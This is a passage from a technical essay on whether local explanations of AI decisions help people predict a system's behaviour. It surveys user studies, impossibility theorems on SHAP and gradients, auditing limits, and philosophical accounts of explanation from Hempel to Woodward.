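| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed ("If CT scans were free…") | 36% | 40% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced with a related one | 76% | 80% |
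| Quantity changed ("all birds" to "some birds") | 82% | 84% |

The volunteers' written comments help explain the pattern. Volunteers did well when the follow-up question touched on a criterion stated in the explanation. For instance, an explanation that mentioned free school lunches for eligible pupils helped with a question about who was guaranteed lunch. Explanations often didn't cover follow-ups that reversed a condition. Some explanations distracted volunteers. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred from this that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

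Language models gained far more on these tests. A weaker one, GPT-3.5, gained about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger one, GPT-4.1, about 15. But the models could decline to predict, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas the volunteers had to choose yes or no. In one condition, the share of questions GPT-4.1 answered rose from 74.5% to 91.0%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 83.5% to 88.6%. Together these raised its overall score from 62.2% to 80.7%. If it had guessed at random whenever it declined, it would have scored about 75% and 85%, a gain of 10 points instead of 18.5.

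The explanation increased the number of questions answered without reducing accuracy. This is a benefit, but it isn't comparable with the volunteers' two points.

Models also can't simply stand in for people. When both predicted the same items, the models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but that was on the narrower question of what an explanation implies. It is therefore unclear how far Mayne's results would apply to human readers.

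### Reasoning compared with highlighted sentences

The same two researchers compared self-explanations with feature attributions in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three fairly small models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The attributions came from a program that alters parts of the passage and records how the probability of the model's answer changes. The researchers put these results into words, for example by quoting the most influential sentence. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

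| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The prompts in the paper's appendix give GPT-5 mini the questions and the first answer but not the passage, so an explanation that quotes or describes the passage supplies facts that the predictor otherwise lacks. This weakens what would otherwise be excellent evidence for step-by-step reasoning and quite good evidence for attributions given as whole sentences. In one example, GPT-5 mini guessed that an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded in 1890. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office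 of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

Two of the researchers' checks fit this reading. A sentence picked at random from the passage raised Llama 3's score by about 4.5 points. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini was predicting Llama 3, and it still added 18.2 on average when GPT-5 mini was predicting the other two models. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowledge of the text, which a user with the passage on screen would already have. The attribution contributed something, since the random sentence helped much less than the influential one. But with another predictor, DeepSeek-R1, quoting the influential sentence added only 3.9 points.

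Other studies didn't find the large gap between reasoning and justification. Chen and colleagues found the two about equally precise, and Hong and Roth's earlier study slightly favoured justifications. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models wrote for users were more helpful than the models' raw reasoning. The reasoning averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, so a predictor may have had trouble finding the relevant part. In the passage study, the reasoning averaged fewer than 40 words.

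### Odd behaviour in everyday prompts

Tables and quiz questions have a fixed set of answers and fairly obvious grounds for each. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead studied unexpected behaviour in replies to prompts, most of them from real users. An AI agent picked out an oddity and repeatedly edited the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

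Other models then had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. Some could use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, but none of the tools improved their predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour, using the agent's findings as examples, with mixed results. The researchers had selected surprising behaviour, so this test is harder than Mayne's and provides little evidence about routine answers, but users most need an explanation when a model does something they didn't expect.

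Karvonen and colleagues got better results by training models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a particular edit would change what they had just done. After training, the models predicted this much better, including for prompts from a source they had not trained on. A user could ask such a model about a specific new case instead of trying to infer the answer from an explanation of the old one. But the researchers point out that anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see whether the result changes.

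*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training a model's explanations by scoring each one on how well an outside predictor can use it to forecast the model's behaviour. Its example of an easily tested explanation is "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". That would be a poor policy, but if the model followed it, a reader could predict every refusal. Like "all birds can fly", it explains one answer but amounts to a global explanation.

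### What is left of the sceptic's argument

The sceptic's third premise was that the region where an explanation holds is small, or that users can't tell where it ends. Mayne and colleagues' results weaken the first claim for tables of about ten features, where explanations improved predictions for cases that differed in two features and, to a lesser extent, in more. The results don't weaken the second claim, because self-explanations come with no tested limits and the one about not swerving was as fluent as any other.

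Mayne and colleagues found one modest clue to which explanations deserved trust, which was each model's stated confidence in its answer. Explanations added 11.9 points to the predictors' accuracy when confidence was high and 4.5 when it was low, though low ratings were rare and smaller models didn't follow the pattern consistently. Confident answers were no more likely to be correct than less confident ones.

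The second premise, that a local explanation constrains behaviour only near the explained input, still holds logically. A sentence about all birds, or about never swerving, is worded to cover distant cases, but nothing in the model guarantees that the model will act accordingly. There is also little evidence yet that people can use such sentences to predict distant cases. Chen and colleagues asked a fairly wide range of follow-up questions but had no comparison without explanations. Hong and Roth included that comparison, and their volunteers gained two points with explanations.

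These results are consistent with the first premise, that a forecast needs information about other inputs. Explanations borrowed from other models helped almost as much as a model's own, but they also contain information about that model's answers, because different models tend to weigh pay, age and medical history in similar ways.

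## Mathematical limits on what one explanation reveals

Researchers have proved that, unless the user already knows something about the system, some common explanations place no limit on its output for any input other than the one explained, however close. This goes further than the sceptic's second premise, that a local explanation constrains a system's behaviour only near the explained input. Other theorems identify what a developer could add to make an explanation useful for prediction.

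### Two models with the same score and slope

Suppose a lender scores applicants by income alone and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. If x is income in tens of thousands of dollars, the lender's model could be either of these:

f(x) = 0.5 + 0.1(x − 3)

g(x) = 0.5 + 0.1(x − 3) − 0.2(x − 3)²

An applicant who earns $30,000 scores 0.5 under both models and gets the loan. At that income, both scores rise at a rate of 0.1 per $10,000, so a gradient explanation would be identical for the two models. The models give different scores at every other income. Someone who earns $40,000 scores 0.6 under f and gets the loan, but scores 0.4 under g and doesn't.

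Replacing the 0.2 in g with a larger number lowers the income above which the model refuses the applicant. With 0.2 that income is $35,000, and with 20 it is $30,050. For any raise, however small, some model matches her current score and explanation but would refuse her after the raise.

Suppose the lender also promises that the slope never changes by more than β per $10,000 of income. For someone who earns h × $10,000 more than the applicant, the true score can differ from the straight line by at most βh²/2. Approval is therefore certain if 0.1h is at least βh²/2, which holds when h is at most 0.2/β.

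| Promised limit on the change of slope (β) | Approval is certain from $30,000 up to |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | $130,000 |
| 0.4 | $35,000 |
| 40 | $30,050 |

The applicant has the same explanation in every row. How far she can rely on it depends entirely on the promise.

### Which models an explanation rules out

Günther and von Luxburg's group developed this idea into a general theory. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with a set F of all the functions that the system might be computing, as far as the user knows. Once the user sees the output for an input x₀, she can discard every function that gives a different output there. The explanation E may let her discard more:

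F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)

If the two sets are the same, the explanation is trivial. "Your score is 0.5 because the model gave you 0.5" is trivial, although it is perfectly faithful. A plausible story that the lender invents without looking at the model is also trivial.

Ruling out a few functions isn't enough to make an explanation useful. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Reporting a slope of zero excludes only trees with a step exactly at x₀, and the user still knows almost nothing about the tree. Günther and colleagues therefore ask whether the explanation makes the set of remaining functions less flexible. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions in a set can match random labels. Draw n inputs at random, toss a coin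 to label each one +1 or −1, and find the function in the set that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average result over many draws:

R(F) = average of [ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the label of input xᵢ. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, and a set with only one function has a complexity of 0. With two applicants, a set containing only "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone" has a complexity of 0.5, because its best score is 1 when the coins agree and 0 when they differ.

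An explanation is informative if

R(F_explain) < R(F_predict)

Günther and colleagues proved that a gradient is not informative if F contains every differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. The argument has five steps:

1. Draw n random inputs and label them by coin toss.
2. Take the function in F_predict that matches these labels best.
3. The n inputs will almost surely all miss x₀, which leaves a small gap around it.
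4. Inside the gap, bend the function so that its slope at x₀ equals the slope in the explanation. Its values at the n inputs stay the same.
5. The bent function belongs to F_explain and matches the labels as well as before, so the two sets are equally flexible.

Limiting how fast the slope can change prevents step 4, because bending a function inside a narrow gap requires a sharp change of slope. Limiting only the steepness is not enough, since a tiny wiggle can alter the slope at one point without being steep. Functions that stay very close to a straight line can also have such wiggles, and Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are not informative for these functions either.

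### Explanations that use more than one point

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad and a version of SHAP, all approximate the system around one input. They differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error. A gradient is an extreme case because it depends only on an infinitely small neighbourhood. A method that uses a larger neighbourhood might reveal more.

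SHAP is a feature attribution method that takes the difference between a system's output for one case and its average output, and divides it among the input features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender scores applicants only on income and age, that the average score is 0.40, and that one applicant scores 0.70. Giving random people her income raises their average score to 0.55, and giving them her age instead raises it to 0.45. Income therefore adds 0.15 if it is added first and 0.25 if it is added after age, and SHAP takes the mean, 0.20. Age adds 0.05 if it is added first and 0.15 if it is added after income, for a mean of 0.10. Together, the two features account for the whole difference of 0.30.

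SHAP scores depend on the model's outputs across the whole population, but Günther and colleagues proved that they are not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Apart from the model's average output, the usual version of SHAP uses only inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A sample of other people will almost surely share no exact value with her, so a deep enough tree can give them any outputs and still produce the same SHAP scores for her.

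The table sums up their main results. A counterfactual explanation here is an altered input that gets a different decision, as in "you would have got the loan with an income of $35,000".

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Becomes informative with |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Known limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A known limit on the tree's depth |
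| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | A known limit on the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual | Any differentiable function, or a decision tree of any depth | A known limit on the tree's depth, or on the slope if the user also gets the score of the altered input |

A guarantee about a whole region can also make an explanation informative again. An anchor with a precision of exactly 100% is informative even for trees of any depth. So is a counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest one, because every closer input must then get the original decision. In practice, programs search for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. For gradients, if the slope has a known limit, the developer can guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. The lender's promise about β, for example, would need to hold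 only for incomes near the applicant's.

An anchor can help users forecast a system's output even when it is "not informative" in this technical sense. If new cases come from the population on which the program measured precision, a user who predicts "same output" whenever a rule with 95% precision applies will be right 95% of the time, however deep the tree. The technical result differs because Rademacher complexity lets one choose the function after drawing the sample, so a deep tree can place its 5% of exceptions exactly on the sampled cases. A real system is finished before the next case arrives, so its exceptions can't depend on which case that is. This defence doesn't extend to gradients, which come with no figure for how many other inputs behave in the same way.

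### SHAP, Integrated Gradients and random guessing

Users often want to know something more modest than how the whole system behaves, such as whether a raise would increase an applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods can fail even at this. The family consists of methods with two properties:

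- **Complete.** The attributions for all the features add up to f(x) minus the average output over a set of baseline inputs. SHAP usually takes the training data as its baseline. Integrated Gradients typically uses one reference input, such as a black image.
- **Linear.** If a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

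Developers often cite these two sensible-sounding properties as a reason to trust SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but the properties don't ensure that an attribution shows how changing an input would change the score. If a score depends only on income, for example, they force the attribution for income to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. That difference depends on people far from the applicant, and it need not be related to how a raise would change the applicant's score.

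Suppose incomes are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, and an applicant who earns $30,000 scores 0.5. Here are three models that the lender might have:

| | Effect of a small raise | Average score, $20,000 to $40,000 | Average score, all other incomes | Overall average | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Score rises | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Model B | Score falls | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
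| Model C | Score rises | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

An applicant who takes an attribution of +0.20 to mean that more income would help is right about model A but wrong about model B. Model C can give her the same output as model A at every income between $20,000 and $40,000, yet its attribution has the opposite sign.

The theorem covers any method with both properties and any procedure for reading an answer from the attribution. Let p be the procedure's lowest chance of being right among models whose score rises, and q its lowest chance among models whose score falls. Then

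p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The same limit applies to other questions about how a feature affects the output, such as whether it has any effect.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range in question. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the applicant and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. Third, the user must rely only on the attribution. The theorem still applies to these methods if the slope is limited, because the proof also works with gently sloping pieces.

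The attributions are reliable for linear models, which don't meet the condition on possible models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) addresses the cases in between. For a smooth model, any attribution that has both properties and also meets a sensitivity requirement equals the gradient times the input, plus a remainder that is zero when the model is linear. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects examples, some with continuous models, in which exactly computed SHAP scores are misleading about which features matter.

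Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a plain gradient is enough to answer questions about sufficiently small changes. This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' result, because how small the change must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient. Under the lender's model g, the gradient correctly shows that a $1,000 raise helps but is wrong about a $10,000 raise.

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to decide exactly what the user wants to know and then run the model on altered inputs to find out. An applicant who asks how a $10,000 raise would affect the result needs one extra run. Finding out whether a feature matters anywhere in a range takes more runs. It also requires a known limit on how sharply the model's output can change, because otherwise the effect could be confined to a part of the range too narrow for the runs to find reliably. If the limit means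 that any effect worth finding must show up over at least a tenth of the range, 22 random tries will find it 90% of the time. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test ten pixels together for a small watermark effect with over 90% success. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, and the method requires access to the model, which applicants and passengers rarely have.

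### How many cases an outside auditor needs

People without access to the model could still pool the decisions and explanations they receive. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) imagine an auditor who collects these from many applicants. Each explanation consists of a region around one case and a simple rule that should match the system's decisions there. The auditor wants to estimate how many of the explanations have rules that fail to match the system's decisions in more than a tolerated share of their region.

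An auditor can check an explanation only by seeing other cases that fall inside its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the lowest coverage of any explanation. With too few cases, some combination of model and explanations gives the auditor at least a one in three chance of a bad estimate. They also describe a procedure that succeeds with about the required number. In the example of the braking car, "pedestrian ahead" applied to 8 scenes in 100, so a passenger would see 20 relevant scenes in a drive of 250. If an explanation covered one scene in a million, she would need a drive of 20 million scenes to see as many.

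A constructed dataset shows how small coverage can get. Its points lie on three thin spherical shells, one inside another. The system labels points on the inner and outer shells +1 and points on the middle shell −1. An explanation for a point on the outer shell consists of a ball around the point and a linear rule for the data inside the ball. For any such explanation, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of variables. That limit is one case in 19,683 with 10 variables and about one in 31 billion with 23.

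Coverage can be much higher on real data, as Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues found with their credit data, which also had 23 variables. The theorem about the shells concerns straight-line explanations of a curved pattern. A different kind of explanation would work easily there, since "+1 unless the point is on the middle shell" describes the whole system. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg still expect coverage to be tiny for photographs, because a heatmap of one picture seldom applies to another.

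Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's framework leaves out SHAP, which doesn't define a region. An auditor who can run the model can check explanations much more easily, because she can generate inputs inside the region instead of waiting for them to appear. They conclude that explanations in complex settings need an auditor who can run the model.

### When an explanation carries over to neighbouring cases

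Some theorems give a guarantee instead of a limit. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) bounds the error that matters most for forecasting, which is how far off an explanation of one case is when a user applies it to a neighbouring case. It covers explanations that a program fits to a fixed set of m real cases, giving nearby ones more weight. Leaving out constants, the result is

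error on new cases ≤ error on the m cases + ρ × C × ln m

C measures the flexibility of the simple formulas used as explanations, and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of cases. ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if all the explanations share one neighbourhood and √m if no two neighbourhoods overlap. With no overlap, ρ grows as fast as C shrinks, so collecting more cases doesn't improve the guarantee.

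In tests on several tabular datasets, ρ grew only about as fast as m^0.2 when the neighbourhoods were moderately wide. Ignoring the logarithm, the last term then shrinks as m^−0.3, so ten times as many cases would halve it. Widening the neighbourhoods always made the explanations fit the original cases less well, but over some range of widths it made them fit new cases better. A developer who chooses the width whose explanations best fit the original cases will therefore tend to choose one too narrow for predicting new cases.

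The guarantee applies to the average over many explanations, so any single one could still be poor. For photographs, neighbourhoods of a practical size hardly overlap, which makes the guarantee useless.

Developers can also change the model to suit the explanations. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) adds a penalty during training when a straight-line explanation fits badly around a training case, and proves that the better fit extends to unseen cases under mild assumptions. The penalty doesn't depend on steepness; a lender's score could rise very fast with income and still be easy to predict, as long as it rose in a straight line.

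Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, offer a guarantee that assumes nothing about the model's inner structure. Their simplest example is a loan approval with two stated reasons, income and a low ratio of debt to income. Its "relevance error" is 2%, meaning that 2% of applicants who match on both conditions get a different decision, so the precision is 98%. They extend this to explanations that give up to k features a positive or negative weight. Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is computationally intractable for neural networks. They therefore minimise the fidelity error, which is how badly the weights reproduce the system's outputs on random altered copies, and prove that

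relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)ᵏ × fidelity error

where σ sets how closely the copies resemble the original. Suppose the explanation has five features and a fidelity error of 3%. If σ is 2, each yes-or-no feature changes in about 12% of copies, the multiplier is 1.9, and precision is at least 94%. If σ is 0, half of the features change in a typical copy, the multiplier is 32, and the guarantee falls to a worthless 4%. The number of copies needed grows very slowly with the number of features, so tables with many columns are not an obstacle. But the guarantee is for artificial copies, as it is with anchors, and real applicants may be distributed quite differently.

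### Trained networks and users with background knowledge

The negative theorems allow for very strange functions that developers wouldn't deploy on purpose, so whether the theorems matter in practice depends partly on what functions training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 test cases, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then checked whether the attributions showed which direction raised the output and whether the feature had an unusually large effect.

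SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. The theorem about them therefore describes ordinary trained networks fairly well, not only contrived ones. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, probably because those networks were simple. For such networks, the result of Günther and colleagues about all differentiable functions is too pessimistic. LIME's better results also fit the finding by Chen, Johnson and colleagues that people with LIME could often tell whether raising a variable would raise a model's output.

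On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. But the test treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people looking at a heatmap see a region and name it, for example as "snow". The image result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments in which heatmaps helped people predict a snow classifier's output.

A developer could reasonably promise a low limit on slope and curvature for a loan score, but hardly for a self-driving car. When a distant traffic light turns from green to red, only a few pixels change, but a good driving model has to change its trajectory sharply. A car would be dangerous if small changes in the picture always led to small changes in its path. Günther and colleagues mention that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, but add that these can still be quite complex. Under their theory, any reduction in flexibility also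 counts as informative, even one as slight as learning that a raise of up to $50 is safe, so the theory can't show which limits are low enough to help a user.

The theory represents users' background knowledge as the set F, and a function is either in the set or not. Real users also think some functions are more likely than others. If an applicant correctly believes that lenders are more likely to use gently curved models than wildly curved ones, the gradient will improve her forecasts. The theorem still holds, since she can't rule out any outcome, but the explanation changes which outcomes she considers likely. Similarly, the students who worked out the wolf classifier's snow rule presumably assumed that a classifier that used snow in several photographs would use it in the next. Much of what they learned came from that assumption, which they could not have checked from the highlighted patches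 alone.

Those students also had ten explanations rather than one. Günther and colleagues argue that if each explanation is uninformative, any number of them together will be too. This is easy to see for gradients, because one can change a function only in a small region around each explained input. It doesn't follow from the definition in general, since two pieces of information can be useless separately but useful together. Günther and colleagues leave a theory of many explanations to future work, and expect that a large enough set could reveal, for instance, whether a model relies on a discriminatory feature.

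They nevertheless find it hard to imagine that current local explanations are suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses under the European Union's AI Act, unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. That seems right for audits, where a lender may have a motive to mislead and the auditor shouldn't have to guess from what lenders usually do. But it is too strict for everyday predictions of what a system will do, where a user can do better than chance by relying on unproven regularities.

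Background knowledge can also go out of date. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. If income and spending carry nearly the same information, a lender can retrain its model on the same task, reach the same accuracy and find that the two have swapped places in the ranking. An applicant who learned from last year's explanations that income mattered most therefore cannot assume that it still does. Averaging the attributions over many retrained models gives both features similar credit, but no longer ranks one above the other.

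## Whether an explanation must support prediction

Some people object that prediction is the wrong test of an explanation. A passenger who hurts her neck when a self-driving car brakes sharply wants to know why it braked that time. A true answer may be all she needs, even if it doesn't help her predict what the car will do later. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether explaining an event is the same as predicting it.

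### Explanation as prediction after the event

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argued that explanation and prediction share one structure. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises, because the glass warms and expands before the mercury does, and the mercury then expands more than the glass. The explanation combines facts about this thermometer with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and conduct heat:

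C₁ … Cₖ (particular facts) + L₁ … Lᵣ (general laws) → E (the event)

The arrow means that E follows logically from the facts and laws. Deriving E from them is an explanation if E has already happened and a prediction if it has not. An explanation is therefore fully adequate only if the same information, available in time, would have allowed a prediction. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis.

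Many everyday explanations fail that standard. One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a car that overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that statement alone, since it includes no law and leaves out most of the relevant facts. "The car braked because there was a pedestrian ahead" has the same problem, since in the invented figures the car drove on in two of the eight scenes with a pedestrian.

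The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that such statements are adequate explanations as they stand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* recounts his example of a man whose knee hits a desk and knocks over an inkwell. The man knows why the ink spilled, although he knows no law about knees and inkwells. Hempel replied that the word "caused" implies a law that whenever a knee hits a desk with an inkwell on it, and certain further conditions hold, the inkwell tips over.

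A passenger who reads "pedestrian ahead" also lacks K, which might include the pedestrian's distance, the car's speed and the light. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a weakness in Hempel's reply. People who understand why the inkwell fell usually don't know K, so it is hard to see how their understanding could come from K. This is a good reason to think that an incomplete explanation can still help someone understand an event, but it is no reason to think that she can predict the next one.

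### Paresis and the flagpole

Scriven's best-known counterexample suggests that people can explain what they could not have predicted. Paresis, a brain disease, is a late complication of untreated syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis get it, and most of them don't. When a patient develops paresis, his doctor can explain it by the syphilis, even though the best forecast beforehand was that he would not get it.

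The doctor's explanation would fail under Hempel's later account of statistical explanation, which requires the facts and laws to make the outcome highly probable. Under Wesley Salmon's looser condition, a factor can help explain an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability, as syphilis clearly does.

If the doctor's explanation is a good one, Scriven's case refutes the symmetry thesis, but the explanation still supports some predictions. The doctor can't predict which of his syphilis patients will develop paresis, but he can predict that people without syphilis won't. An explanation of a car's rare mistake could work the same way. Suppose a car brakes for one plastic bag in ten and has just braked for one. A passenger who learns the reason should still expect the car to drive past the next bag, but she can also conclude that it would not have braked here if the road had been clear.

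The flagpole is a counterexample in the other direction. If a pole has height h and the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, the length of the shadow is

s = h / tan θ

With the sun at 45°, a 10 m pole casts a 10 m shadow. Anyone can calculate either length from the other, and both calculations follow Hempel and Oppenheim's pattern, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse. Sawing 2 m off the pole shortens the shadow to 8 m, but the pole stays the same height when the shadow shortens as the sun climbs.

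A related example of Salmon's is a man who regularly takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. As an anchor, the rule "men who take these pills don't get pregnant" would have a precision of 100%, so a user who predicted with it would never be wrong. But it would mislead a man who wanted to know whether he could safely stop taking the pills. Real anchors can have the same fault, because the software often includes variables that played no part in the decision. A user can therefore predict an output correctly without having learned its cause.

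### Explanations that hold within a range

James Woodward's theory of explanation keeps the weaker link with prediction but does not require universal laws. In his view, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. The generalisation behind it must still hold when someone changes those factors, but only within a certain range, called its range of invariance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses his position in relation to biology and economics, where many generalisations seem to explain things even though they have exceptions or hold only in certain places and periods.

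Suppose a spring stretches by 1 cm for every 100 g hung from it, up to 1 kg, beyond which the metal deforms. "The spring is 3 cm longer because of the 300 g weight" is a good explanation, and it supports the prediction that 500 g would stretch the spring by 5 cm. It is still a good explanation of what happened at 300 g even though the relation fails at 5 kg. But if the relation held only at 300 g, it would not explain the stretching at all, because it would give no information about the effect of any other weight.

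This suggests a fairer requirement for local explanations than the symmetry thesis. "Pedestrian ahead" should help a passenger predict what the car would do if at least some details of the scene changed, such as at the same crossing without the pedestrian. It doesn't have to help them predict what the car will do at a red light or on a motorway, but it should come with a statement of which situations it covers.

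Mittelstadt and colleagues make much the same demand, comparing local explanations with scientific models. Scientists often use approximations that are accurate for the phenomenon they are studying but may be inaccurate over a wider domain. In 2018 Mittelstadt and colleagues thought that researchers in explainable AI built such models but generally avoided testing them and establishing where they were accurate. Calling such a model an "explanation" suggests reliable knowledge of how the system works, which may give users false assurance. This criticism applies less to anchors, or to the boxes that Dhurandhar and colleagues computed around LIME explanations, but it still applies to most heatmaps and self-explanations.

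Another of Salmon's examples shows how an explanation could state its range. A patient recovers quickly from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. Salmon's account requires the chance of a quick recovery for every relevant group of patients as well as for hers. With invented percentages:

| | Took penicillin | Did not take penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strain | 90% | 40% |
| Resistant strain | 40% | 40% |

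"She recovered quickly because of the penicillin" is true of a patient with the ordinary strain. A doctor who sees a table of recovery rates with penicillin for each strain also learns which future patients the drug won't help. A developer could publish a similar table for a car, showing the share of scenes in which it brakes for pedestrians by day and by night.

### What people want explanations for

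How wide a range an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Assigning responsibility for a past event requires very little range. A court might hold a tyre manufacturer liable because the car would have stayed upright on a sound tyre, even if burst tyres seldom overturn cars. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025) calls the right to explanation a frequent prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action. An explanation used for this purpose must above all be faithful, since a plausible but false reason could put the blame on the wrong company. Prediction may still matter for the developer, because liability for negligence often depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm.

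Contesting a decision also concerns a single case. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they don't know the reasons. A loan applicant who learns that the lender recorded her income as $3,000 instead of $30,000 can object without predicting anyone else's result. She may have to show that the mistake affected the decision, but the lender can check this by rerunning the system with the right figure. Proving discrimination is harder, because she needs to know how the system treats people who differ from her only in sex or race. An explanation of her own case may not reveal this, just as the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' driving dilemma did not indicate that sex mattered.

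A developer looking for a fault can use an explanation to decide what to test. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted that an incomplete explanation may show where further research should go. If a heatmap highlights snow, the developer can collect photographs with and without snow and test the classifier on them. If the explanation is wrong, she loses an afternoon, so explanations may be useful for this purpose even if they are often wrong. But before she decides whether to release the system, she needs to know how often the fault will recur, which she can learn only from the tests.

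To decide when to rely on a system, a user must predict whether its next output will be right, whereas most experiments measure whether users can predict what the output will be. Someone who knows that the classifier uses snow to identify wolves can predict that it will call a husky on snow a wolf, but she will recognise the mistake only if she can tell that the animal is a husky. A hospital can choose a translation system by its error rate without being able to predict a single sentence it produces. An explanation helps users decide when to rely on a system if it shows which kinds of input the system tends to get wrong.

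### Advice on what to change

People who have been refused something often want to know how to get a different answer next time. Any reply is a forecast, because it concerns the system's output for an input that it hasn't received yet. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.55 on this formula:

score = 0.01 × income in thousands of dollars + 0.05 × years in current job

An applicant who earns $30,000 and has been in her job for four years scores 0.50, and the lender refuses her. It correctly tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of $35,000. Here are three things she might do before applying again.

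| | Income | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets an immediate raise | $35,000 | 4 | 0.55 | Approved |
| Moves to a better-paid job | $38,000 | 0 | 0.38 | Refused |
| Waits a year | $30,000 | 5 | 0.55 | Approved |

The lender's statement is a true account of the first refusal, whatever she does next. But it fails as advice if she changes jobs, because it relies on her income rising while everything else in the formula stays the same. It also leaves out the easiest option, waiting. All three results depend on the lender still using the same formula when she reapplies.

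*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* notes that programs generate local approximations for general use, without knowing what the recipient wants to do with them. An approximation may therefore be wrong for the change the recipient has in mind, like the straight lines fitted to the wavy score curve. A lender can avoid this problem by running the model on the changed input, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. It should also tell the applicant which other facts have to stay the same.

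### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

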